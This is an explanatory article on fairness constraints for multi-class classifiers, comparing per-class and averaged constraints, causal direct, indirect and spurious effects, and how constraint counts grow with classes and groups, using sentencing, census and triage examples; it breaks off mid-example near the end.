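# Per-class and averaged fairness constraints in multi-class prediction

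## Why more than two outcomes create a choice of fairness constraint

A classifier is a model that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of outcomes, called classes. The number of classes is written C. A bank's classifier might sort loan applications into "approve" and "refuse", while a hospital's might place each arriving patient on one of five triage levels. Most classifiers first estimate a probability for every class, say 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and then choose a single label, usually the class with the largest probability. Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, call the first step the "score function" and only the second the "classifier". The distinction matters because people are affected by the label, and two groups with similar average probabilities can still receive very different labels.

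People who share a value of a sensitive attribute, such as race or sex, form a group. Researchers on group fairness compare what a classifier does across groups, and they often build fairness into the model as a constraint. Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026), in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*, write the problem like this:

minimise P(h(X) ≠ Y) subject to γᵢ(h) ≤ εᵢ for i = 1, …, n

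Here h is the classifier, X the features of a case and Y its true class, so the first expression is the error rate. Each γᵢ measures one disparity between groups, and εᵢ is the tolerance, the largest disparity the developer will accept. With a tolerance of 0.05, two groups may differ by up to five percentage points. Xian and Zhao point out that a solution always exists for the common criteria, because a model that gives everybody the same class treats all groups alike, but such a model is useless. In practice, the developer must first list the disparities to constrain and then find the most accurate model that stays within the tolerances. The list is short in two-class problems, but with more classes the developer must decide how long to make it.

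### From two classes to three

Take two groups, A and B, and write Ŷ for the predicted class. The per-class effect for class y is the difference between the groups in the probability of that class:

D(y) = P(Ŷ = y | B) − P(Ŷ = y | A)

Suppose a bank approves 60% of applicants in group A and 50% in group B. It then refuses 40% and 50%, so D(approve) is −0.10 and D(refuse) is +0.10. The two effects must be equal and opposite because each group's probabilities add up to one. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* that equal rates of positive predictions imply equal rates of negative ones. Limiting one effect to 0.05 therefore limits the other to 0.05, so one constraint covers both. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths rule", which *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*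 (2018) cites as a related but weaker constraint, also concerns a single rate. It requires the selection rate of every race, sex or ethnic group to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate.

With three classes, the effects still add up to zero, but knowing one effect no longer determines the others. A developer who forces D(1) to zero ensures only that D(2) and D(3) are equal and opposite, and they could be +0.30 and −0.30. In general, C − 1 of the C effects can vary independently. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the contrast geometrically in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, where two-class fairness requires matching one rate, whereas multi-class fairness imposes coupled constraints on a vector of probabilities.

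A small example, which later sections use again, makes this concrete. Suppose a model sorts defendants into three bands of prison sentence, at these rates:

| Class | Group A | Group B | Effect, B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (short) | 0.30 | 0.40 | +0.10 |
| 2 (medium) | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 3 (long) | 0.30 | 0.40 | +0.10 |

Group B receives the medium sentence half as often as group A and both extremes more often. A one-versus-rest comparison reduces the problem to two classes by singling out one class and merging the others. Singling out the long sentence leaves a merged category with a rate of 0.70 in group A and 0.60 in group B. The comparison shows this gap of 0.10 but not the gap of 0.20 on medium sentences. Grazioso and colleagues warn that one-versus-rest audits can miss such gaps. They also point out that many legally relevant decisions, such as credit tiers, triage levels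 and academic outcomes, are not binary.

### Three criteria for several classes

The effects so far have been differences in how often each group receives a class, regardless of the true class. Other criteria take the true class into account, but the two-class versions rely on true and false positives. Dentcheva and Tian (2026) note in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures* that these don't exist when no class is the positive one. Xian and Zhao give definitions that don't need a positive class. In the versions below, τ is the tolerance and s and s′ are any two groups.

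**Statistical parity**, also called demographic parity, requires the model to predict each class at the same rate in every group, up to the tolerance.

|P(Ŷ = y | s) − P(Ŷ = y | s′)| ≤ τ for every class y

**Multi-class equal opportunity** requires recall to be equal across groups for every class. Recall is the share of a class's true members that the model classifies correctly.

|P(Ŷ = y | Y = y, s) − P(Ŷ = y | Y = y, s′)| ≤ τ for every class y

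**Equalized odds** extends the comparison to mistakes. For every true class j, each predicted class k must be equally likely in every group.

|P(Ŷ = k | Y = j, s) − P(Ŷ = k | Y = j, s′)| ≤ τ for every pair of classes j and k

The last two are easiest to picture with a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. Each entry is the share of people in the row's class who receive the column's label. In *Blackbox Postprocessing for Multiclass Fairness*, Putzel and Lee (2022) define equal opportunity as having the same diagonal in every group's confusion matrix, and their strictest form of equalized odds as having the same entire matrix. They justify the stricter version with a model that predicts whether a person will reoffend within one year, two years, three years or never. Predicting three years when the true answer is one is a much worse error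 than predicting three when it is two, so the rate of each error should match across groups. For a college that sorts accepted applicants into regular admission, admission with a scholarship and an honours programme, they think equal opportunity may be enough, since every outcome is a good one.

Unlike equal opportunity and equalized odds, statistical parity does not depend on the true classes. A model that makes no errors has a recall of one in every group and so satisfies both of those constraints, but it violates exact statistical parity whenever the true classes are distributed differently across groups. Grazioso and colleagues give the example of a disease that is more common in one sex, where a clinician has no reason to want equal rates of diagnosis in men and women. However, because statistical parity needs no true labels, it is helpful where those labels are missing or reflect past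 discrimination.

The equal-and-opposite relation between two classes also depends on the criterion. It holds for statistical parity, and within each row of the confusion matrix because each row adds up to one. Recall for different classes comes from different rows, so one class's recall does not determine the other's, and a two-class model can have a recall gap of +0.10 on both classes. The usual two-class version of equal opportunity avoids this complication by considering only the favourable class, but with several classes there may be no such class to pick, as Dentcheva and Tian's remark implies.

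Differences in how constraints are named and how unfairness is measured can mislead a reader who moves between papers. Grazioso and colleagues found that multi-class equal opportunity is also called "Overall Accuracy", and they propose "Diagonal Equality" instead. Xian and Zhao compare groups with each other, while Zhang and colleagues compare each group with the whole population. The same tolerance is looser under Zhang and colleagues' convention, because two groups that are each within 0.05 of the population rate can be 0.10 apart.

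### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

A difference in rates does not show how it arose, and whether it is objectionable can depend on its cause. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) use the example of admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, where men were 14% more likely than women to be admitted. Applicants chose a department, and both gender and department could influence the decision. An admissions office that considered gender directly would be discriminating, but a gap that arose because men and women applied to different departments might be acceptable. Plečko and Bareinboim connect the direct use of gender to the legal doctrine of disparate treatment, which forbids using the protected attribute in the decision. A related doctrine, disparate impact, covers neutral practices with unequal results but makes allowance for business necessity, so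 a court may accept some indirect effects and reject others.

Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding*, apply this kind of analysis to the prediction of prison sentences, with race as the sensitive attribute. They split the disparity into three effects:

- The direct effect runs straight from race to the sentence. A defendant would receive a different sentence if their race were different and their record stayed the same.
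- The indirect effect runs through intermediate variables. Race may have influenced earlier court verdicts, perhaps illegitimately, and the resulting record then lengthens the sentence.
- The spurious effect comes from common causes of race and the outcome, so changing a defendant's race would not change it. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, give birthplace as an example: it is associated with race, partly through historical segregation, and may also affect a risk score.

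The formal definitions rest on counterfactuals. Let Ŷ(s) be the class a person would receive had they belonged to group s. Let Ŷ(s, M(r)) be the class they would receive had they belonged to group s while the intermediate variables M took the values they would have had in group r. For members of group A and class y, a move from A to B then has these effects:

direct: P(Ŷ(B, M(A)) = y | A) − P(Ŷ(A) = y | A)

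indirect: P(Ŷ(A, M(B)) = y | A) − P(Ŷ(A) = y | A)

spurious: P(Ŷ(A) = y | B) − P(Ŷ = y | A)

The spurious effect leaves everyone's actual group unchanged and compares people in B, treated as if they were in A, with people in A.

Schröder and colleagues express the total gap as the direct effect from A to B, minus the indirect effect from B to A, minus the spurious effect from B to A. Some invented numbers for the long sentence in the running example show why two of the effects are subtracted. Members of group A receive the long sentence at a rate of 0.30. If the model treated them as members of B but their records stayed the same, the rate would be 0.35, so the direct effect is +0.05. If their records also changed to what they would have been in group B, the rate would be 0.38. The actual members of group B receive the long sentence at a rate of 0.40. Measured from B to A, the indirect effect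 is therefore −0.03 and the spurious effect is −0.02, and subtracting both from +0.05 gives the total gap of +0.10.

Splitting the gap in rates into separate effects can change the explanation for it, because a single difference in rates does not separate the mechanisms involved. Rho and colleagues examined COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, and found a positive spurious effect for African-American defendants compared with all others and a negative direct effect for older defendants compared with younger ones.

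The split into direct, indirect and spurious effects applies to each class separately, so a model with three classes has three of each. Each kind of effect is a difference between two sets of class probabilities, so its values add up to zero over the classes, just as the plain differences do. The causal version therefore has the same problem as the plain differences, a longer list of values to constrain, for each of the three kinds of effect.

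### The choice between one average and every class

Schröder and colleagues train their model to predict well while keeping each of the three effects within a tolerance that the user sets. In their case study, they used the US Survey of Prison Inmates to predict drug offenders' sentences in months, up to a maximum of one year. The model without fairness constraints tended to predict much longer sentences for non-white offenders than for white ones, while the constrained model predicted similar lengths for both. Because the predicted outcome is a number rather than a class, they could limit each effect on the expected sentence, which takes three constraints in total.

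Three constraints also suffice in their two-class setting. They argue that discrimination against women compared with men mirrors discrimination against men compared with women, so one direction is enough. This argument about groups does not by itself explain why the second class needs no separate constraints, which follows from the equal-and-opposite relation between the two classes.

For more than two classes, Supplement E.4 of their paper offers two options. The developer can limit the expected value of each effect over all the outcomes, which again takes three constraints. Or the developer can limit each effect for every outcome separately, which takes three times the number of classes. Writing D(y) for any one of the three effects, and w(y) for weights that add up to one, the options are:

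averaged constraint: |Σ w(y) D(y)| ≤ τ

per-class constraints: |D(y)| ≤ τ for every class y

Schröder and colleagues call the second option more fine-grained and provide a training algorithm for it, but they warn that it can be "highly challenging" when there are many classes. They say the choice of option for a given problem is "left to the practitioner".

The choice between per-class and averaged constraints also arises without a causal model. Statistical parity, multi-class equal opportunity and equalized odds all set a limit for every class, so averaging over classes relaxes them. Such averaging is common when measuring fairness. Dentcheva and Tian describe the standard approach as computing a rate for each class and group and then aggregating, for example by taking the largest difference between groups for each class and averaging those differences over the classes. This average uses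 only the sizes of the differences, whereas the averaged constraint in the formula above keeps their signs, so positive and negative effects can cancel.

In the running example, the model would fail per-class constraints on all three sentence bands at a tolerance of 0.05. At 0.10 it would fail only on the medium band, and at 0.20 it would pass. Under an averaged constraint, whether the model passes depends on the weights as well as the tolerance. Putting all the weight on the medium band gives an average of −0.20, while weighting the three bands equally gives zero.

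## What an average over classes measures and what it hides

The zero that equal weights give in the running example is not a coincidence, because every model gives it. Each group's class probabilities add up to one, so

Σ D(y) = Σ P(Ŷ = y | B) − Σ P(Ŷ = y | A) = 1 − 1 = 0

Suppose a model gave every member of group A a short sentence and every member of group B a long one. Its effects would be −1, 0 and +1, the largest possible, but their unweighted average would still be zero. An averaged constraint on class rates can therefore restrict a model only if its weights are unequal. With equal weights, every model satisfies it, even at a tolerance of zero.

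Figures from Grazioso and colleagues show the identity in real data. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to sort people in US census records into three classes: low income with less education, low income with more education, and high income. The absolute differences between the rates for men and women were 0.0487, 0.3228 and 0.2741 respectively. The largest equals the sum of the other two, as it must if the signed difference for that class has the opposite sign to the others.

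Because of the identity, adding the same number to every weight leaves the weighted sum unchanged, so only the differences between weights matter. With two classes, the weighted sum is (w(1) − w(2)) × D(1). Any unequal weights therefore limit the only independent effect, and averaging only rescales the tolerance. With three classes, the constraint limits only one combination of the two independent effects, which can still vary in the remaining direction as far as the probabilities allow. With C classes, there are C − 2 such directions.

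Per-class constraints imply the averaged one. If every effect is within 0.05 of zero, so is any average of them with non-negative weights that add up to one. With three or more classes, the averaged constraint does not imply the per-class ones.

### Two readings of the "expected effect"

The "expected effect" in Schröder and colleagues' averaged option can be read in at least two ways, and the choice of reading can change whether a model counts as fair.

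An average over classes can mean the effect on the mean outcome. If class y has the numeric label v(y), this effect is Σ v(y) D(y), which for plain differences is the mean label in group B minus the mean label in group A. The main training objective of Schröder and colleagues takes this form. It suits numeric outcomes such as a criminal sentence in months. It also suits two classes labelled 0 and 1, because the mean label is then the probability of class 1 and the effect is D(1). In a footnote, they call the expectation a reasonable choice for regression and binary classification, and say that for several classes researchers also commonly use quantiles or per-class constraints.

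Nabi and Benkeser (2024) likewise work with continuous or binary outcomes in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*. They treat some causal pathways from the sensitive attribute to the outcome as unfair, and require the mean change in the outcome to be zero when the attribute changes along those pathways only. One number is enough for these outcomes because a mean of months, or of zeros and ones, is easy to interpret.

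The other reading weights each effect by how common its class is, giving Σ P(Y = y) D(y). This needs no numeric labels, but it measures something odd. In a data set with equally common classes, the weights are equal and the constraint is empty. If the frequencies come from the model's own predictions and the groups are the same size, the average works out as

½ (Σ P(Ŷ = y | B)² − Σ P(Ŷ = y | A)²)

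A sum of squared probabilities is large when most people receive the same class. The average therefore compares how concentrated the predictions are in each group, regardless of which classes people receive. Suppose group A receives short, medium and long sentences at rates of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and group B at rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The frequency-weighted average is zero, although people in group B are six times as likely to receive a long sentence. With labels 0, 1 and 2, the mean label is 0.5 in group A and 1.5 in group B, so the effect on the mean reflects the gap.

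The effect on the mean is therefore the more useful interpretation, and Schröder and colleagues probably intend it, given their main objective. The rest of this section uses this interpretation for class rates.

### How the numbering of classes changes the result

The effect on the mean depends on the labels. In the running example, labelling short, medium and long sentences 0, 1 and 2 gives:

0 × 0.10 + 1 × (−0.20) + 2 × 0.10 = 0

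The mean label is 1.0 in both groups, and the model passes at any tolerance, although the groups' rates of medium sentences differ by 0.20. Now code the medium band as 2 and the long band as 1:

0 × 0.10 + 2 × (−0.20) + 1 × 0.10 = −0.30

The model and its predictions are the same, but the model now fails at a tolerance of 0.05. Of the six ways to assign the labels 0, 1 and 2 to the three bands, two give an effect of zero and four give an effect of 0.30 in one direction or the other.

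Most people would reject the second coding for sentence bands because it puts the bands out of order. But many classes have no order, and their codes may just follow the alphabet. The census classes of Grazioso and colleagues, which mix income with education, are a borderline case. The per-class gaps there imply an effect on the mean label with an absolute value of about 0.23, 0.37 or 0.60, depending on which class gets the middle number. A developer with a tolerance of 0.30 could therefore pass or fail the same random forest by renumbering its classes.

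A non-zero effect on the mean shows that at least one class differs between the groups. With labels 0, 1 and 2, the largest per-class gap must be at least half the size of the effect on the mean, so an effect of −0.30 implies a gap of at least 0.15 in at least one class. An effect of zero doesn't show whether any class differs.

Cancellation matters more in training than in measurement, because an optimiser can satisfy the averaged constraint by creating a new gap. Suppose group A has the rates from the running example, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and an unconstrained model gives group B rates of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The effects are −0.10, 0 and +0.10, and with labels 0, 1 and 2 the effect on the mean is +0.20. Moving a fifth of group B from medium to short sentences can bring the effect on the mean to zero. Group B's rates are then 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, as in the running example. The averaged constraint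 holds, but the gap on long sentences is still 0.10 and the largest gap has doubled to 0.20. Whether a real optimiser makes this change depends on which change reduces accuracy least, but the constraint allows it.

*OxonFair* (2024), which presents a fairness toolkit, reports a related problem. Directly minimising a signed measure of bias produced classifiers with a strong bias in a new direction, so the toolkit minimises the absolute value for each group instead. An averaged constraint takes the absolute value of the total, which prevents an overall reversal, but it does not take the absolute value for each class, so biases in different classes can still offset each other.

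### When an average is meaningful

The case for averaging is strongest when the classes are ordered and the distances between them are meaningful. Suppose typical sentences in the three bands are 2, 4 and 12 months. The mean is then 5.8 months in group A and 6.4 months in group B, a difference of 0.6 months that does not appear when the labels 0, 1 and 2 are averaged. If the typical sentences were 2, 7 and 12 months, the means would be equal. This comparison is useful for finding out whether one group serves more time on average, but it does not show whether the groups receive each band equally often. Short sentences offset long ones in the mean, which does not help the defendants who receive the long ones.

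Kleindessner, Samadi and colleagues (2021), in *Pairwise Fairness for Ordinal Regression*, study fairness for ordered classes such as "bad", "okay", "good" and "excellent" job applicants. They considered treating the task as ordinary regression with an existing fairness method. They point out that the developer would have to choose the numeric encoding carefully, because not every encoding that preserves the order works, and would need a rule for turning a predicted number back into a class.

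Their alternative, pairwise demographic parity, uses the order of the classes but not the spacing between them. It requires that when one person is drawn at random from each group, each is equally likely to receive the higher predicted class. This is equivalent to statistical parity when there are two classes and weaker when there are more. The running example satisfies it exactly, since the person from group A and the person from group B each have a 0.34 probability of receiving the longer sentence, and otherwise they tie. The cancellation therefore occurs even without the arbitrary spacing.

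The pairwise measure does detect a general shift along the scale, which may be what matters most. Kleindessner and colleagues used a standard model for ordered classes to sort US communities into eight levels of crime, then compared communities that were more than 80% white with the rest. The probabilities of the two possible orderings differed by 0.76.

They also describe a case where comparing every class would not address the main concern, a marketplace that predicts the quality of cars on a scale from one to ten. Vendors would mostly care whether their cars unjustifiably lose comparisons with competitors' cars, and less whether a car of true quality three is equally likely to receive a seven whoever sells it. For this case they propose a version of the pairwise measure that takes true quality into account. The argument seems right for long, finely graded scales, where one step matters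 little, but it is weaker for three sentence bands.

Known harms or benefits can also justify unequal weights, even when the classes have no natural order. If each class has an agreed value to the person who receives it, using those values as weights makes the weighted sum the difference in mean value between the groups. Kleindessner and colleagues sketch a variant for ordered classes that counts only harm. A person is harmed when the predicted class is less preferable than the true one, and the amount of harm depends on how far apart the two classes are. The average harm must be the same in every group. Because favourable errors count as zero, they cannot offset unfavourable ones. However, many small downgrades in one group can still balance a few severe ones in another.

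Some classes, such as medical specialties or types of job, have no defensible spacing and no agreed costs, so their signed average depends on an arbitrary numbering. A developer who wants a single number then needs an unsigned summary, such as the largest per-class gap.

### Recall gaps can cancel too

Multi-class equal opportunity limits the gaps in recall between groups, which need not add up to zero across classes. If one group has lower recall for every class, even an unweighted average of the gaps shows this. Averaging recall gaps is therefore less risky than averaging gaps in class rates, but gaps in opposite directions can still cancel.

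Take two classes. In group A, recall is 0.9 for class 1 and 0.5 for class 2. In group B it is 0.5 and 0.9. The gaps are −0.40 and +0.40, and they average to zero. Overall accuracy combines the recalls in the same way, because a group's accuracy is the sum over classes of the class's share of the group times its recall. If both classes are equally common, accuracy is 0.7 in each group:

group A: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7

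group B: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7

This model would satisfy a constraint requiring equal accuracy across groups, even though the error rate for class 1 is 10% in group A and 50% in group B. The result also depends on the mix of classes. If class 1 made up 80% of each group, accuracy would be 0.82 in group A and 0.58 in group B. Equal recalls do not guarantee equal accuracy either. If recall were 0.9 and 0.5 in both groups, but class 1 made up 80% of group A and 20% of group B, the accuracies would again be 0.82 and 0.58.

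Grazioso and colleagues give a medical example in which a model classes patients as routine, urgent or emergency with 85% accuracy in every group. In one group, its only errors are marking routine patients as urgent, a minor inconvenience. In another, its only errors are marking emergency patients as routine. If emergencies made up 20% of the second group, the model would recognise only a quarter of them.

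Their census experiment shows a similar contrast in actual predictions. Accuracy differed by 0.037 between men and women, while the largest gap between them in any entry of the confusion matrix was 0.334. An average always looks smaller next to a maximum, but a ninefold difference is too large to dismiss for that reason.

Signed scores can also cancel in models that assign several labels at once, where the zero-sum identity does not apply. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2022), in *Men Also Do Laundry*, study bias amplification, the extent to which a model exaggerates associations between groups and labels in its training data. They coloured corner pixels in images of handwritten digits and trained models to predict the digit's group and the pixels. In one model, the association with the group rose by 0.61 percentage points for one pixel and fell by 0.60 for another, so the standard measure showed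 almost no amplification. Because these changes are tiny, the experiment shows how cancellation happens but gives little evidence of how much it matters in practice. Zhao and colleagues note that reporting every score separately would reveal the problem but make models cumbersome to compare, so they average absolute values instead.

### Averages over groups and individuals

With more than two groups, a fairness measure can also average effects over values of the sensitive attribute. Schröder and colleagues discuss a measure that finds the causal effect on the mean outcome of belonging to each group instead of a reference group, then averages these effects. They suggest it as a relaxation for cases where the separate effects cannot be identified from the data, but advise caution because large positive and negative effects can cancel. If one group's mean sentence is two months above the reference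 and another's is two months below, the average is zero. Per-class constraints don't prevent this cancellation if the developer averages each class's effect over groups, so each class needs a separate limit for each comparison between groups.

Unfair effects on individuals can also cancel out in an average. Chikahara, Sakaue and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint*, consider hiring for a physically demanding job, where it is unfair for gender to influence the decision directly but may not be unfair for it to do so through physical strength. An existing method constrains the mean unfair effect across all applicants. They object that this mean can be zero even when the effects are large and positive for some applicants and large and negative for others.

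Their setting has two outcomes, but effects can also cancel out with three, even under per-class constraints. Suppose that changing defendants' race in the model's input moved a third of them from short to medium sentences, a third from medium to long, and a third from long to short. Every defendant's sentence would change, but every per-class effect would be zero because the rate of each class would stay the same. Per-class constraints prevent cancellation between classes, but each effect is still an average over people. *Fair Enough?* (2023) says more generally that coarser measures average out more, and that Plečko and Bareinboim call individual-level measures more powerful for this reason.

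Chikahara and colleagues explain why averaging the absolute size of each person's effect cannot solve this problem. It requires knowing the decision a person would receive under each value of the sensitive attribute, but the data contain the relevant characteristics under only one value. If half of all applicants would be hired if everyone had one value, and half if everyone had the other, the mean effect is zero, but the share of applicants whose own decision would change could be anything from none to all.

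They therefore penalise an upper bound on that share. The bound is twice what the share would be if the two decisions were statistically independent, and computing it requires only the two overall hiring rates. On census data with two income classes, constraining the mean effect brought it close to zero but left the bound large, while their penalty reduced both.

The stronger guarantee reduced accuracy more. On the census data, accuracy was 83.2% without constraints, 81.2% with the mean constraint and 75.2% with their penalty. About 76% of people in that data set earn $50,000 or less, according to Grazioso and colleagues, so predicting the lower class for everybody would have been about as accurate as using the penalty. This is unsurprising given the penalty's form, because the bound approaches zero only when nearly everyone receives the same decision.

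## How the number of constraints grows with the number of classes

Limiting the direct, indirect and spurious effects takes three constraints with averaging, however many classes there are, and 3C constraints when each of C classes is constrained separately. That is 15 constraints for five classes and 84 for 28. Schröder and colleagues give each constraint its own tolerance and its own multiplier, a weight that the optimiser adjusts when the model violates the constraint. A developer can therefore be stricter about long sentences than about short ones, but has to set 84 tolerances when there are 28 classes.

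The count of 3C covers one direction of comparison because Schröder and colleagues treat the two directions as mirror images. This is true for plain differences in rates, but direct effects can differ in size between directions. The direct effect from A to B concerns members of group A with their own records, while the direct effect from B to A concerns members of group B with theirs. Limiting both directions requires 6C constraints.

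### Counts for the group criteria

For the criteria that need no causal model, Xian and Zhao (2024), in *Optimal Group Fair Classifiers from Linear Post-Processing*, give the number of constraints left after removing redundant ones. With G groups, the counts are:

- statistical parity: G(C − 1)
- multi-class equal opportunity: GC
- equalized odds: GC(C − 1)

With C classes, statistical parity needs C − 1 constraints per group, one fewer than requiring equal recall for every class, because a group's prediction rates add up to one and its recalls need not. Equalized odds constrains the whole confusion matrix, which has C² entries. Each of the C rows adds up to one, so C(C − 1) constraints per group are enough.

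The table gives the counts for two groups, with the causal effects for comparison.

| Constraints | Formula | C = 2 | C = 5 | C = 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal effects, averaged | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Causal effects, per class | 3C | 6 | 15 | 84 |
| Statistical parity | 2(C − 1) | 2 | 8 | 54 |
| Multi-class equal opportunity | 2C | 4 | 10 | 56 |
| Equalized odds | 2C(C − 1) | 4 | 40 | 1,512 |

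Equal opportunity and equalized odds are the same criterion when there are two classes, because the recall in each row of the confusion matrix determines the only other entry. With 28 classes, equalized odds requires 27 times as many constraints as equal opportunity.

The last column matches BiasBios, a data set of online biographies sorted into 28 occupations. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025), a study of closed language models, reports using Xian and Zhao's method on this data set to equalise recall only. The paper says this was because gaps in recall dominated the unfairness and full equalized odds would have required more computation. By the formulas above, this choice reduced the number of constraints from 1,512 to 56. It also left unconstrained which wrong occupations the model predicts. For example, a model could correctly classify male and female surgeons at the same rate,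 but misclassify the remaining women as nurses and the remaining men as physicians.

*Biased Heritage* (2025), a study of facial expression recognition, describes a criterion between equal opportunity and equalized odds. It requires each class to have equal recall and an equal rate of false alarms across groups. With two rates per class in each group, 28 classes would require 112 constraints. The criterion would limit how often the model wrongly predicts "nurse" in each group, but not which occupations those people actually have.

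Fairness constraints are only part of the problem an optimiser has to solve. Xian and Zhao use a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and the constraints are all linear. It has one variable for each pair of input and class, and one constraint for each input to make its class probabilities add up to one. With 10,000 distinct inputs and 28 classes, the program has 280,000 variables and 10,000 constraints before the developer adds any fairness constraints.

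### Comparing groups with a central value

With two groups, a single difference D(y) describes each class, so C − 1 limits might seem enough for statistical parity instead of 2(C − 1). The doubling comes from a method designed for larger numbers of groups. Comparing every pair takes G(G − 1)/2 comparisons per class, which is one for two groups but 45 for ten. Xian and Zhao instead compare each group's rate with a central value q, which the optimiser chooses separately for each class. If the groups' rates for a class are u₁, …, u_G, then

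|uᵢ − uⱼ| ≤ τ for every pair of groups

if and only if there is a q such that

|uᵢ − q| ≤ τ/2 for every group

If all the rates are within τ/2 of q, no two of them can be more than τ apart. Conversely, if no two rates are more than τ apart, the midpoint between the highest and the lowest is within τ/2 of every rate.

The central value q is the midpoint between the lowest and highest group rates, which is not always the mean. Suppose four groups have rates of 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, and the tolerance is 0.10. The midpoint, 0.35, is within 0.05 of every rate. The mean, 0.325, is 0.075 below the highest rate, so using it as q with the same 0.05 limit would reject a model that meets the tolerance.

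This method takes one comparison per group for each class, so the number of constraints grows linearly with the number of groups. Relative to comparing every pair of groups, it doubles the count for two groups, leaves it unchanged for three and reduces it for four or more. With ten groups and 28 classes, it takes 280 constraints instead of 1,260.

Linear growth can still produce many constraints when the groups combine several attributes. Xian and Zhao note that the number of constraints grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Two sexes, five racial categories and four age bands make 40 groups, and equalized odds with 28 classes then requires 30,240 constraints. Treating the three attributes separately reduces this to 8,316, but a model could then treat older women of one race badly without violating any constraint.

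### Why papers report different counts

For statistical parity with two groups, Boubekraoui and colleagues write 4C inequalities, 112 for 28 classes, where the table above has 54. They compare each group with the whole population and write each equality as two inequalities, one for each direction. For group A and one class, with u_A as the group's rate and ū as the population's, these are:

u_A − ū ≤ 0 and ū − u_A ≤ 0

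With two groups, two directions and C classes, there are 4C constraints. Xian and Zhao count both directions as one constraint on an absolute value, which gives 2C. Leaving out one class reduces this to 2(C − 1).

Half of the 4C inequalities are redundant if the tolerances are equal, because the larger group is within the tolerance whenever the smaller one is. The population rate is an average of the two groups' rates, weighted by size. If group A makes up 80% of the population and the groups' rates are 0.10 apart, A's rate is 0.02 from the population rate and B's is 0.08.

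Xian and Zhao revised and retitled their paper in December 2024, and the current version also gives different totals from the first. Its table of criteria no longer has a column of counts, but its linear program keeps every class, so it has GC constraints for statistical parity, GC for multi-class equal opportunity and GC² for equalized odds. *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* (2025) also gives GC² for equalized odds, and includes a variant that compares each group with all the others combined.

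For two groups, the different conventions give these counts:

| Convention | Statistical parity, C = 5 | Statistical parity, C = 28 | Equalized odds, C = 5 | Equalized odds, C = 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct difference between groups, one class left out | 4 | 27 | 20 | 756 |
| Central value, one class left out | 8 | 54 | 40 | 1,512 |
| Central value, every class | 10 | 56 | 50 | 1,568 |
| Population rate, every class, both directions | 20 | 112 | 100 | 3,136 |

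At a tolerance of zero, the conventions describe the same requirement for each criterion, but their counts differ by a factor of four or more, so comparing raw counts between papers is misleading. Growth rates are more informative, since under every convention the count grows roughly in proportion to C for statistical parity and to C² for equalized odds.

The number of constraints also does not measure how demanding they are. Boubekraoui and colleagues offer a criterion that imposes both statistical parity and equalized odds, with 4C + 4C² inequalities. For 28 classes this is 3,248, only 112 more than for equalized odds alone. Yet Xian and Zhao point out that, at a tolerance of zero, generally only a model that ignores its input can satisfy both criteria.

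### When one class can go without a constraint

Leaving out one class is safe for statistical parity if the tolerance is zero, because the last effect must be zero if all the others are. It is also safe with two classes at any tolerance. With three or more classes and a tolerance t above zero, the gaps in the constrained classes can all have the same sign, and the last class then has to offset their total:

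|D(C)| = |D(1) + … + D(C − 1)| ≤ (C − 1)t

In the running example, if the developer sets a tolerance of 0.10 and constrains only short and long sentences, the model passes even though the gap on medium sentences reaches this limit, at 0.20.

The limit on the unconstrained class loosens as the number of classes grows. Schröder and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.02 in their simulations, which had two classes. With 28 classes, the same tolerance would allow a gap of 0.54 in the unconstrained class. At a tolerance of 0.05, the other 27 constraints would not restrict that class. A model could place everyone in group A in the unconstrained class and spread group B evenly over the other 27, at about 3.7% each. Every constrained gap would be below 0.05, but no one in group A would share a class with anyone in group B.

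A developer could keep the last class within a tolerance of 0.05 by dividing the tolerance for the other classes by C − 1, but with 28 classes this would reduce theirs to about 0.002. Constraining the last class directly is much simpler and raises the number of constraints only from 54 to 56. Leaving it out removes 1/C of the constraints, so the reduction is smallest when there are many classes, which is also when the possible gap is largest. G(C − 1) is therefore best read as the count for exact parity, and GC is the safer count when there is a tolerance.

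For equalized odds, the same problem can occur in every row of the confusion matrix. If the developer leaves the diagonal entry of each row unconstrained, recall can differ between groups by up to (C − 1)t. Constraining every entry takes 1,568 constraints instead of 1,512. Multi-class equal opportunity has no redundant class to leave out. For the causal effects, the 3C formula gives six constraints for two classes, although three are enough. With three or more classes and a tolerance above zero, all 3C are needed.

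### Worst cases under unobserved confounding

These arguments assume that the developer can calculate each effect. Unobserved confounding, where the data omit some common causes, can make this impossible. In the prison example, these might include family background or housing. Schröder and colleagues therefore consider every causal model that fits the data and keeps the confounding below a strength chosen by the user. The upper bound on an effect is its largest value in any of these models, and the lower bound is its smallest. The training constraint applies to whichever bound is further from zero. Per-class constraints then require 6C bounds, or 168 for 28 classes, while averaged constraints require six.

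Within any one causal model, each kind of effect sums to zero across the classes, but the bounds on these effects don't have to, because the worst case for each class can come from a different causal model.

Suppose defendants have light, moderate and serious records at rates of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30, and the classifier gives them short, medium and long sentences respectively. The developer wants to know how the sentences would change if the defendants had been of a different race, which might also have changed their records. Because of confounding, the developer knows only that each rate would be between half and twice its current value, and that the rates would still add up to one.

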